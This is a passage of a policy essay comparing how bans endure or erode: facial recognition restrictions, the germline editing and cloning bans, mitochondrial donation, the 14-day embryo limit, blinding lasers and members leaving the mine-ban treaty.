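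The right to sue didn't prevent San Francisco's borrowed searches. A person can sue only after finding out about the search, and police rarely mention it. The Markup describes a man in Jacksonville, Florida, whom police identified with facial recognition and arrested for selling $50 of cocaine, leaving the search out of their report. In Miami, police wrote in arrest reports only that they had identified protesters by "investigative means". San Francisco's remedy is also weak because residents can get a court order but no damages. Activists sued under the same surveillance ordinance over police access to private cameras during protests in 2020, but a judge ruled for the city.

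Damages have worked better against companies. Illinois has no general ban, but a 2008 law requires private companies to get consent before collecting face data, and people can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. A company with millions of users could owe billions. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, and in November 2021 it shut down the system that suggested names for faces in photos, though it cited wider public concern. Clearview settled another case in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the US, and to sell nothing to Illinois police for five years, until 2027.

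In the compliance model, the Illinois law sets a high penalty (*F*), and the chance of being caught (*p*) is reasonably high because a company that scans millions of people is hard to hide. Both are close to zero for an officer who emails a photo to a friend. Requiring police to disclose every face search to the defendant would raise *p* more than a larger fine would.

### Why did some bans end?

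Rising crime is the usual explanation for the reversals, and it gave opponents of the bans a strong argument, but whether they won seems to have depended on local politics. In May 2022 Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* linked the retreat in Virginia, and those expected in California and New Orleans, to crime and to lobbying by the technology's developers. The timing fits in New Orleans, where murders rose about 80% between 2019 and 2021 and the mayor and police wanted the ban lifted. But over the same two years murders roughly doubled in Minneapolis and more than doubled in Portland, Oregon, and both cities kept their bans.

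Lobbying against bans has also had mixed results. Amazon lobbied Portland for the first time, spending $12,000, and local business groups asked for exceptions for banks, hotels, shops and airlines. The council still passed the broadest ban in the country, with an exception for businesses that need facial recognition to comply with other laws. Developers may have more success with state legislatures, where one vote can let them sell to police across the state. Virginia and California gave up their statewide restrictions, though Vermont, a much smaller market, kept its ban.

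Improvements in accuracy don't fit the timing of the repeals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the software for the US government, found that the share of searches that failed to find a matching photo fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. Most of that improvement came before San Francisco's ban. Better accuracy probably did influence the law that replaced Virginia's ban, since legislators could require a score of 98% on a federal test.

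The errors that worried the bans' supporters also persisted. NIST reported in 2019 that many programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The Post counted at least seven wrongful arrests by 2024, and six of those arrested were Black. By April 2026, the ACLU had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests.

New Orleans and Boston could buy the same software at the same price, so low cost can't explain why New Orleans reversed its ban and Boston didn't. It does explain why police evaded bans by asking neighbouring departments to run searches for them. A department that already has a licence can run another search at no extra cost and in a few minutes of an officer's time, so it has no reason to refuse.

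### New restrictions in 2026

Milwaukee's police department announced a moratorium on all use of facial recognition in February, which suggests that cheap and accurate software has not made bans untenable. The day before, at a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission, a police inspector had admitted that officers were still borrowing searches, and one commissioner said the commission had not known. The department also dropped its plan to acquire the software. In its statement, it called facial recognition useful but said public trust was "far more valuable", and it mentioned "national circumstances". The county sheriff also backed out of an agreement to explore Biometrica's software.

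The Milwaukee moratorium is easy to undo because the police chief imposed it by directive and can lift it without a vote. A 2023 state law had already taken away the commission's power over police policy. The department said the moratorium would last until it had worked out a formal policy with the city. Neither the department nor the sheriff had changed position by the spring, but the chief had suggested that police would almost inevitably use the technology someday.

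At the federal level, a moratorium bill has failed to pass for six years. Members of Congress first introduced it in June 2020, with no time limit, as Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) reported at the time. They tried again in 2021 and 2023, and most recently in September 2026. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) describes the current version:

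- Federal agencies couldn't use facial recognition or similar technologies until Congress passed another law allowing it.
- States and cities would lose some federal grants unless they adopted similar moratoriums.
- Courts couldn't admit information that agencies had obtained in violation of the law.
- Individuals and state attorneys general could sue.

The grant condition and the evidence rule would both make borrowed searches less useful. Sponsors now emphasise immigration enforcement, where agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) describes a narrower bill from February that would bar only the two main immigration agencies from using the technology. Neither bill has become law.

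Cities have moved faster against cameras that read licence plates. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Secure Justice, which found that 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock, a leading supplier, since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Most of these decisions probably weren't bans. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and contracts that customers chose not to renew, and a city that lets a contract lapse can sign a new one later.

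San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end police use of the readers, and 5–2 to withdraw permission for the city's camera-equipped streetlights. Three members who had supported the readers in 2025 changed sides, two of them after learning that police had used the system to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation (PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026)). The police said the tracking was authorised. The same night, the council renewed permission for dozens of other police surveillance technologies.

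San Diego's procedure mattered because the city council reviews its surveillance tools every year. This makes any permission more fragile, since council members have to revisit it. California's sunset clause made the state's ban more fragile in the same way.

New Bedford, Massachusetts, banned Flock license plate cameras in November. Its council overrode the mayor's veto 8–3, though the contract had already expired and the cameras had been off since August (The Providence Focal, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*, 2026). The council in Providence, Rhode Island, voted for a ban on 3 December, but the mayor has promised to veto it (The Providence Focal, *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers*, 2026).

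These votes are evidence more about politics than about facial recognition. Plate readers became cheap and common years ago, and councils that had approved them changed their minds after seeing how police and federal agencies used them. Widespread use can create opposition as well as support. Murders had also been falling nationally since 2022, which made the crime argument less urgent.

### The companies that stopped selling to police

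Within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face-matching software, Rekognition. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell facial recognition to American police until a national law governed it.

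Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. The pause covers police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. It doesn't cover the facial recognition that Amazon's Ring subsidiary began offering on its video doorbells in December 2025.

Congress hasn't passed the national law that Microsoft set as its condition for resuming sales. In 2024 the company also forbade American police to use its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's promise was looser. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric system for the British government, including face matching. IBM said this wasn't the general-purpose technology it had given up.

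Two of the three voluntary pauses have lasted more than six years on their own terms, and the third depends on what counts as "general-purpose". They probably had little effect on police, because specialised companies such as Clearview, NEC and Idemia kept selling facial recognition. A voluntary pause restricts a technology only if the companies that pause supply most of the market. Amazon had only a few known police customers, whereas DJI could limit most American drone flights by changing its own software.

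### Europe's ban on live scanning

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. It also covers other ways of identifying people at a distance, such as by their gait. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*) and has lasted 22 months so far. The law counts a search as real-time even after a short delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by recording a crowd and scanning the video a few minutes later.

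Police can still scan crowds for three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- locating suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass its own law allowing such uses. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each one, although in an emergency they can start scanning first and apply within 24 hours. For serious crimes, the rule therefore works like a strict licence requirement. Routine scanning, such as checking everyone in a shopping street for people with unpaid fines, remains banned.

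The AI Act's ban does not cover searching a stored photo after a crime. The Act treats such searches as high-risk, so police may run them if they follow additional rules. European law therefore permits most of what San Francisco forbids its police to do. The EU also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying photos from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own.

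Enforcement against the police depends on national governments. Companies that break the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. Hungary became an early test in 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil rights groups argued that this use of facial recognition broke the AI Act, because attending a banned march is a minor offence. Whether the Act's ban applied depended partly on how quickly the police ran their searches, because European law gives them much more freedom to identify marchers from photographs afterwards.

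## Why has the ban on germline editing held so far?

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. A third child followed. These are still the only publicly known births from edited embryos, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, although editing tools have become much more accurate since. Most countries with a policy on such births forbid them, and nearly all scientists have avoided the practice. But the ban hasn't yet faced a hard test, because embryo editing isn't safe and very few couples need it.

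Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or early embryos. A child who grows from an edited embryo can carry the change in every cell and pass it on to later generations. Doctors can edit a patient's other cells, which is called somatic editing and doesn't normally affect the patient's descendants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CRISPR treatment of this kind, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. In some countries, including Britain and the United States, researchers can edit embryos in a laboratory as long as nobody implants them. The ban covers starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

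### National laws and the Oviedo Convention

Many of the laws are older than CRISPR, which dates from 2012. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, took effect in December 1999. It allows changes to a person's genome only for medical purposes, and only if the aim isn't to change the genome of any descendants. About thirty countries have ratified it, and each sets its own penalties. Britain and Germany never signed, but both have criminal laws of their own. In Britain, anyone who implants an edited embryo can go to prison for up to ten years.

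Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020. Of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None expressly permitted it, and the other 21 had unclear rules or none on this point.

The treaty has been in force for 27 years, but for more than half of that time nobody had a practical way to edit a human embryo. It is fairer to measure how long the ban has held from April 2015, when a Chinese team published the first attempt to edit human embryos with CRISPR, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

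### The American budget rider

The United States relies on a rider, a policy condition attached to a spending bill, that takes up about 100 words in the annual law funding the FDA. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people has to apply to the FDA, and it may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. According to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, the latest version of the rider bars the FDA from spending money on receiving an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification, and prevents any such application from taking effect. The 30-day period therefore never begins, and anyone who went ahead without an application would be breaking the ordinary drug laws.

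The rider first appeared in a House bill in June 2015 (Reardon, 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*). It became law that December. It expires with the spending law that contains it, so Congress has to renew it every year, and has done so for every budget year from 2016 to 2026.

The rider in effect has a one-year sunset clause. California's moratorium on facial recognition also had a sunset clause, and it expired the first time the clause came due. Legislators would have had to pass a separate bill to keep it. The rider, by contrast, is part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, and drafters usually start from the previous year's text, so it tends to survive unless somebody takes it out.

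In 2019, Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, removed the rider on human embryo editing from the 2020 version. The full committee put it back, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, complained that the rider prevented the FDA from judging any case on its merits, but she and Bishop both accepted the amendment restoring it. After hearing from colleagues, Bishop had come to see the rider as a safeguard until the committees that normally write health law took up the question, but those committees have not replaced it.

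Some observers told NPR (2025) that the rule could change under the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and has supported in vitro fertilisation (IVF). But the House Appropriations Committee kept the rider in its bill for the 2027 budget year and listed it among the provisions that support the administration. The full House then passed the bill with the rider, according to Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*.

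### How scientists restrain one another

Scientists have called for a pause several times. In March 2015 a group that included Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, published an article in Science that strongly discouraged any attempt at clinical germline editing. In March 2019, after the births in China, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed an international moratorium of perhaps five years. Governments never adopted it. In May 2025 two scientific societies and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, asked for ten years. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, they estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". The industry group's members also have a commercial reason to want a pause, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the market for somatic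 treatments.

None of these calls is binding, but scientists depend on institutions that can refuse to help:

- Journals. The leader of the Chinese team that edited embryos in 2015 said that Nature and Science had both rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds. No journal has published He Jiankui's account of the births.
- Funders. For three decades, Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions.
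- Patent holders. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newest editing methods, told Undark that its written licences prohibit "any use for human germline modification". Non-profit institutions don't need a written licence for internal research.
- Clinics. An edited embryo is no use to parents unless a fertility clinic transfers it, and in countries such as Britain a clinic that did so would lose its licence.

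The norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos has lasted, but the norm against editing embryos in the laboratory has weakened a great deal. Nature began publishing embryo-editing studies in 2017 and published two more in 2026. The University of Cambridge says one of those two, by a team led from Cambridge, was funded mainly by the charity Wellcome, with support from Britain's Medical Research Council. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, says in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities. The agreement can't have been strict, because laboratories in Oregon and New York had been editing embryos for years.

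### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui worked at a university in Shenzhen and recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman didn't. His team used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter a cell. Some people are born with a mutation that disables the gene, and they rarely catch HIV. Neither of the twin girls born from the experiment had that mutation. Both had new mutations that nobody had studied, and one girl kept a working copy of the gene. The medical benefit was doubtful anyway, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm.

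None of the restraints stopped the team. According to the Chinese court, it forged an ethics approval and had other men take blood tests in place of the fathers, who had HIV and so were barred from fertility treatment under Chinese rules. The doctors didn't know that the embryos they transferred had been edited. Several American scientists knew of the plan or suspected it, and some objected privately, but none spoke out publicly.

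Journalists were able to expose He Jiankui's experiment only because he wanted recognition. His team had listed the trial in a public Chinese registry, where a reporter for MIT Technology Review found it on 25 November 2018, three days before He Jiankui was due to speak at a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong. The Associated Press, which had been working on the story with his cooperation, reported the births within hours. An edited baby looks like any other, so a clinic that wanted to keep the births secret might well have succeeded. The lack of other known births is therefore weaker evidence that the ban has held than it may seem.

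In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. No independent party has assessed the children's health, according to Zimmer (2026), though He Jiankui said in January that all three were healthy.

At first the case strengthened the ban. China changed its criminal code in 2021 so that anyone who implants an edited embryo can go to prison for up to seven years. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry said this would be premature, and no births followed. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent six years studying embryo editing, told Undark that nobody seemed to be pushing to use it in clinics until several companies appeared in 2025.

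Since then the norm has looked weaker. In a column reposted by the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, a Boston journalist describes hearing from scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so. They are presumably thinking of what happened to He Jiankui. If enough of them speak up, the others will have less to fear, and the norm could weaken quickly because it depends on their silence.

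### The $5,000 embryo and the start-ups of 2025

Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the start-up Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo would cost only about $5,000, a figure repeated by cybertechmag (2025). A single IVF cycle in the United States usually costs more than $15,000, and gene therapies for adults routinely cost millions of dollars per patient. Harrington says embryo editing is cheaper because correcting a few cells is far easier than correcting the hundreds of billions in an adult body, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. The equipment isn't a serious obstacle either. Stanford law professor Hank Greely thinks a laboratory for IVF and genetic testing might cost only a few million dollars to set up, according to 王's *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* (2026). Greely worries that rich people will try embryo editing and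 that babies will be born seriously ill.

The $5,000 is an entrepreneur's estimate of the procedure's price. It leaves out the research needed to show the procedure is safe, which Mikhalchenko expects to be very expensive.

Three American companies with an interest in edited babies drew attention in 2025:

- Bootstrap Bio, in California, advertises an interest in intelligence. Its co-founder has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.
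- Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, presented itself as the company that would do this openly. It closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" on social media, while the press release for Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, called it a "constructive conclusion".
- Preventive says it will first find out whether editing can be safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering experiments outside the US, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

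None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States, where the rider stops it from going beyond the laboratory. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company was still testing its technology on cells in September. Manhattan Genomics closed less than a year after its public launch, apparently for reasons other than the law or the science.

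### What the Columbia experiment found

The best recent evidence on safety comes from Dieter Egli's lab at Columbia University. In 2020 the lab tried to repair a gene for inherited blindness with ordinary CRISPR, which cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to mend the break. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost the entire chromosome. In its new study, the lab used base editing, which nicks one strand and changes a single letter of the genetic code. The researchers injected the editor into donated one-cell embryos, let them divide, and read the DNA of individual cells. They changed an A to a G in the cholesterol gene PCSK9 and in two haemoglobin genes, HBG1 and HBG2. They chose these genes because they were already well studied, and none of the embryos carried a disease mutation that needed fixing.

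In a June 2026 preprint, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues reported much less damage from base editing than from CRISPR. In the CRISPR group, 17 of 48 tests failed to detect the targeted stretch of DNA, which suggests large deletions, lost chromosomes or unrepaired breaks. All 151 tests in the base-editing group found it intact. When the team injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the cells examined had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither.

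The limits were serious, though:

- Only about a third of the embryos injected with the protein reached the later stages of development. When the team injected the editor as RNA instead, all 19 embryos stopped growing early.
- Seven of the nine embryos tested for it were mosaics, with different versions of the gene in different cells.
- The editor aimed at the haemoglobin genes also changed DNA at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, one of them almost as often as the intended target. The editor aimed at PCSK9 made hardly any such errors.

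The version that Nature published in September was less favourable than the preprint. Large deletions did occur after base editing, though much less often than with CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Egli concluded that it "is currently not possible" to edit embryos for patients safely. According to the preprint's title, there were no chromosomal alterations, so a company that relied on it in June would have underestimated the risk.

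Mosaicism is the hardest of these problems because the usual safety check can miss errors that only some cells carry. A clinic can remove only a few cells from an embryo without harming it, and it takes them from the outer layer, which forms the placenta rather than the child. If 10% of an embryo's cells carry a harmful error, spread at random, a test of five cells has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it. Jerabek and colleagues suggest editing between about 5 and 12 hours after fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA, so that the editor has two copies of the gene to change instead of four. Egli says the laboratory has reduced mosaicism since the preprint's experiments.

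The laboratory will next look for ways to avoid it, with money from Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for diseases and predicts traits such as height and intelligence. The federal ban on funding such work was meant to restrain embryo research, but in this case it has left the funding to a company that describes itself as a natural route for bringing these technologies into clinics.

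### Is it the ban, or the technology?

The ban may have had little to do with the lack of edited babies. Editing is dangerous, and most couples who might want it can more safely make several embryos by IVF, test them, and implant one without the disease they risk passing on. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, asks why anyone would replace a method that clinics have used "safely and effectively 15 million times since 1978".

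Genetics supports this argument. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to fall ill, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. If one faulty copy is enough and only one parent has it, each embryo has a one in two chance of having the disease, and the chance that all five have it is one in 32. Screening is certain to fail only when every embryo must inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies.

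Such couples are extremely rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year could benefit from editing for this reason. Perhaps 200 couples in India are at risk of passing on beta thalassaemia this way, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa are at risk of passing on sickle cell disease. These figures are minimums, because editing could also help couples who produce only one or two embryos per cycle and find that all of them are affected.

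Embryo editing can change single genes, but few parents need that. Demand for enhancement could be much larger. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. But hundreds or thousands of genes influence a trait like intelligence, and Egli thinks three to five edits per embryo may be the limit, so editing can't yet produce such enhancements. In the compliance model, the benefit *B* of breaking the ban is therefore small for most people, whatever the procedure costs.

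Still, poor evidence doesn't usually keep a product out of fertility clinics. Doctors began injecting single sperm into eggs in the early 1990s after little animal testing, and the practice spread worldwide within a few years. Nucleus sells predictions of a future child's IQ that geneticists criticise as inaccurate. Neither practice faced a ban. The comparison isn't exact, since a bad prediction doesn't damage an embryo, but it suggests that without a ban some clinics would already offer embryo editing.

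The two explanations predict different things:

| What to look for | If the ban and the norm matter most | If safety and low demand matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with no ban | Clinics move there and births follow | Few or no births there either |
| Congress drops the rider | Companies soon apply for trials | Hardly anyone applies |
| A laboratory solves mosaicism | Births remain very rare where the ban applies | Pressure for repeal, then births |
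| Scientists' private views | Many would go ahead if they could | Most think it is too early |

The evidence is mixed. Companies have talked about working in Honduras and the Emirates, but nobody is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo there. Berry said that with good funding it could probably be done abroad in one to two years, while Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready. The lack of births in permissive countries supports the sceptic's view, but the norm could also help explain it, since scientists who work abroad still risk being shunned at home. Some researchers also keep their doubts private, which suggests that the norm has an effect.

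Safety concerns and low demand probably explain why there is no large market for embryo editing. The ban and the norm better explain why there have been so few reckless attempts, since one scientist with a modest team edited embryos in 2018 with much worse tools than today's. The ban's effective life so far is about eleven years, but for most of that time it restrained very few people.

### Human cloning

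Human reproductive cloning has been possible in principle since July 1996, when scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human in the thirty years since. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed one in December 2002 but never offered proof.

Danger is a clearer reason than cost or law for why the norm against human cloning has held. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep made 277 attempts to get one lamb. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 females and got two healthy babies. Cloning also offers parents little that IVF with donated eggs or sperm can't, apart from a genetic copy of one person, which few people want. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, because companies clone pets for around $50,000. Law can't be the whole reason either, because the United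 States has never passed a federal law against human cloning, although many countries ban it and a 1998 protocol to the Oviedo Convention prohibits it. As with germline editing, the norm has agreed with most people's interests, so its survival is weak evidence that it would hold against strong demand.

### Mitochondrial donation

Britain lifted part of its germline ban when a technique called mitochondrial donation began to work and some families had no good alternative. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have their own 37 genes, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into an egg or embryo from a donor with healthy mitochondria. Daughters born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to their children, so the change is heritable.

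The House of Commons approved mitochondrial donation in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, after several years of scientific reviews and public consultation. The government made the exception easier to accept by arguing that the technique wasn't genetic modification, because it leaves nuclear DNA unaltered. The fertility regulator must license the clinic and approve each patient. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born under these rules. Britain now has a strict licence requirement for mitochondrial donation, since applicants who meet the conditions can get permission, but it still bans editing nuclear DNA.

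The United States did the opposite in the same year. The rider covers any heritable genetic modification of an embryo, and the FDA treated mitochondrial donation as one. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple in 2015, before the rider became law, and transferred the embryo in Mexico. The baby was born in April 2016. The FDA refused Zhang's request for American trials and told him to stop advertising the procedure, as Worthy News' *Trump Administration Calls to End Marketing of 3-Parent Embryo Experiments* reported. A clinic in Ukraine was soon using a similar method to treat infertility.

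Doctors therefore took mitochondrial donation abroad instead of waiting for American approval. The same rider blocks germline editing, but nobody is known to have taken that abroad in eleven years. The most likely explanation is that mitochondrial donation worked well enough to sell, which supports the sceptic's view that inadequate technology has held germline editing back.

### The 14-day limit

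The 14-day limit forbids researchers to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than two weeks. An American ethics board suggested it in 1979, and Britain made it law in 1990. At around 14 days a line called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. Supporters of the limit treated this as the point when an individual begins to exist. Compliance was also easy to check, and both sides of the argument over embryo research could accept the limit.

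For 37 years the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive for much longer than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew them for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Only five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many institutions follow, dropped its ban on exceeding 14 days and recommended that reviewers judge proposals case by case where national law allows.

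National laws have been slower to change. Britain's fertility regulator has recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days, but Parliament hasn't done so. In the Cambridge editing study published in June 2026, researchers still did not let any embryo develop beyond 14 days, according to Nature Asia (2026).

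## What do bans on weapons, supersonic flight and geoengineering add?

Few couples need embryo editing, so the ban on it has rarely faced strong demand. The ban on anti-personnel mines is harder to maintain, because mines cost almost nothing and several armies now believe they need them. Three other cases help to separate the effect of low cost from the effects of usefulness and secrecy. Blinding lasers are cheap but offer armies little. Supersonic airliners are expensive and impossible to hide. Many governments could afford to cool the planet with solar geoengineering, but none has tried.

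| Case | Start | Who enforces it | Cost of a breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Treaty adopted 1995, in force 1998 | Member states, without inspections | A few hundred dollars for a hand-held laser that can injure eyes | In force |
| Anti-personnel mines | Treaty signed 1997, in force 1999 | Member states, through national criminal law | From a few dollars to about €100 a mine | In force, but five European members have left |
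| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | FAA | Billions of dollars to develop an airliner | In force, with repeal proposed |
| Solar geoengineering | Informal norm from the 1970s, first US state ban in 2024 | Mainly scientists, funders and campaigners | $1–10 billion a year at a useful scale | Norm weakening, at least three state bans |

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 a United Nations conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Countries that join the protocol may not use these weapons or transfer them to anyone, but it doesn't forbid making them. Because it covers only weapons designed to blind, armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if the beam sometimes injures somebody's eyes.

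The ban on blinding laser weapons would not be expensive to break. The FAA receives more than 10,000 reports a year of people shining lasers, mostly hand-held ones, at aircraft. Yet no army has adopted blinding lasers as a normal weapon.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the protocol, credits the ban, and in 2015 it cited the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. The best evidence that the ban mattered is that the weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company was advertising a tripod-mounted laser for export, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted one that could blind anyone looking through a gunsight. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon the same month the conference adopted the protocol.

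The law professor Rebecca Crootof replied the same year that the protocol was a poor precedent. Sceptics like her point out that blinding lasers have limited use. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually aim a rifle at him too, and goggles or smoke may stop the beam.

### Why some weapons bans work

Crootof and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, have each compared weapons bans across history. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) combines the two studies into what is now the main account of why such bans succeed or fail. Watts lists six features that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon, including how widely armies have deployed it and whether field hospitals can treat its wounds. Crootof lists eight factors, including how narrow the ban is and which countries sign it. Both scholars say the weapon's effectiveness is arguably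 the most important factor.

Scharre and Lamberth sort these factors under two headings. A ban is desirable to states if the weapon seems more horrible than useful. It is feasible if four conditions hold:

- States agree clearly on what the ban forbids.
- They are able to comply, even during a war.
- They can tell whether others are complying.
- The ban needs the cooperation of only a few countries.

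They count a ban as successful only if it restrains what states do, which is close to asking about its effective life.

States sometimes give up useful weapons as well as useless ones. Poison gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. But most armies have given it up, because they find it repugnant and expect an enemy to use it in return.

Scharre and Lamberth see some merit in both sides of the laser dispute. Permanent blinding struck people as unusually cruel, and the protocol left armies a substitute by permitting "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. In the compliance model, the benefit *B* of breaking this ban is therefore only the small extra advantage of blinding somebody for life instead of for a few minutes. The protocol probably stopped the American weapon, but low military value better explains why, 31 years later, no government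 has sought to revive it.

### The mine ban and the five countries that left

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, bans its members from making, keeping, transferring or using mines that a victim sets off. It has no inspectors, but members must report on their stockpiles and make violations a crime under their own laws. Members have destroyed more than 53 million mines, by the convention's own count.

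By late 2025, the Mine Ban Treaty bound 166 countries and 31 remained outside (Landmine Monitor, 2025), including Russia, China and the United States. The treaty still seems to have influenced some countries that never joined. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States had stopped making new mines and had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It transferred none until 2024, when the Biden administration offered some to Ukraine.

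In 2025, five members gave notice that they would leave. The table counts their membership from the year they joined, using the dates in *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026).

| Country | Joined | Exit took effect | Years bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | December 2025 | About 22 |
| Estonia | 2004 | December 2025 | About 21 |
| Latvia | 2005 | December 2025 | About 20 |
| Finland | 2012 | January 2026 | About 14 |
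| Poland | 2012 | February 2026 | About 13 |

Falling costs can't explain these exits, because a basic mine had cost only a few dollars since before the treaty. The threat had changed. All five countries border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) study of the Finnish decision, found several causes, including political shifts in Finland and the United States, but gave most weight to what Finland had learned from the war about Russian strategy and tactics. In the compliance model, *C* stayed near zero and *B* rose sharply.

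The pattern of exits fits this explanation. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in the treaty. No member far from Russia gave notice in 2025.

The five countries probably also expected little punishment. Members expressed "regret" in the final report of their annual meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak. Leaving alongside allies who had the same reason must have made the criticism easier to bear.

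The treaty's exit rules may even have led countries to leave sooner. A member has to give six months' notice, and it can't leave while fighting a war. Ukraine tried to get around this in July 2025 by "suspending" the treaty, which the other members said it had no right to do. The rule is meant to hold countries to the ban when they are most tempted to break it. But a government that fears an invasion can see what happened to Ukraine and leave while still at peace.

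### What the five have done since

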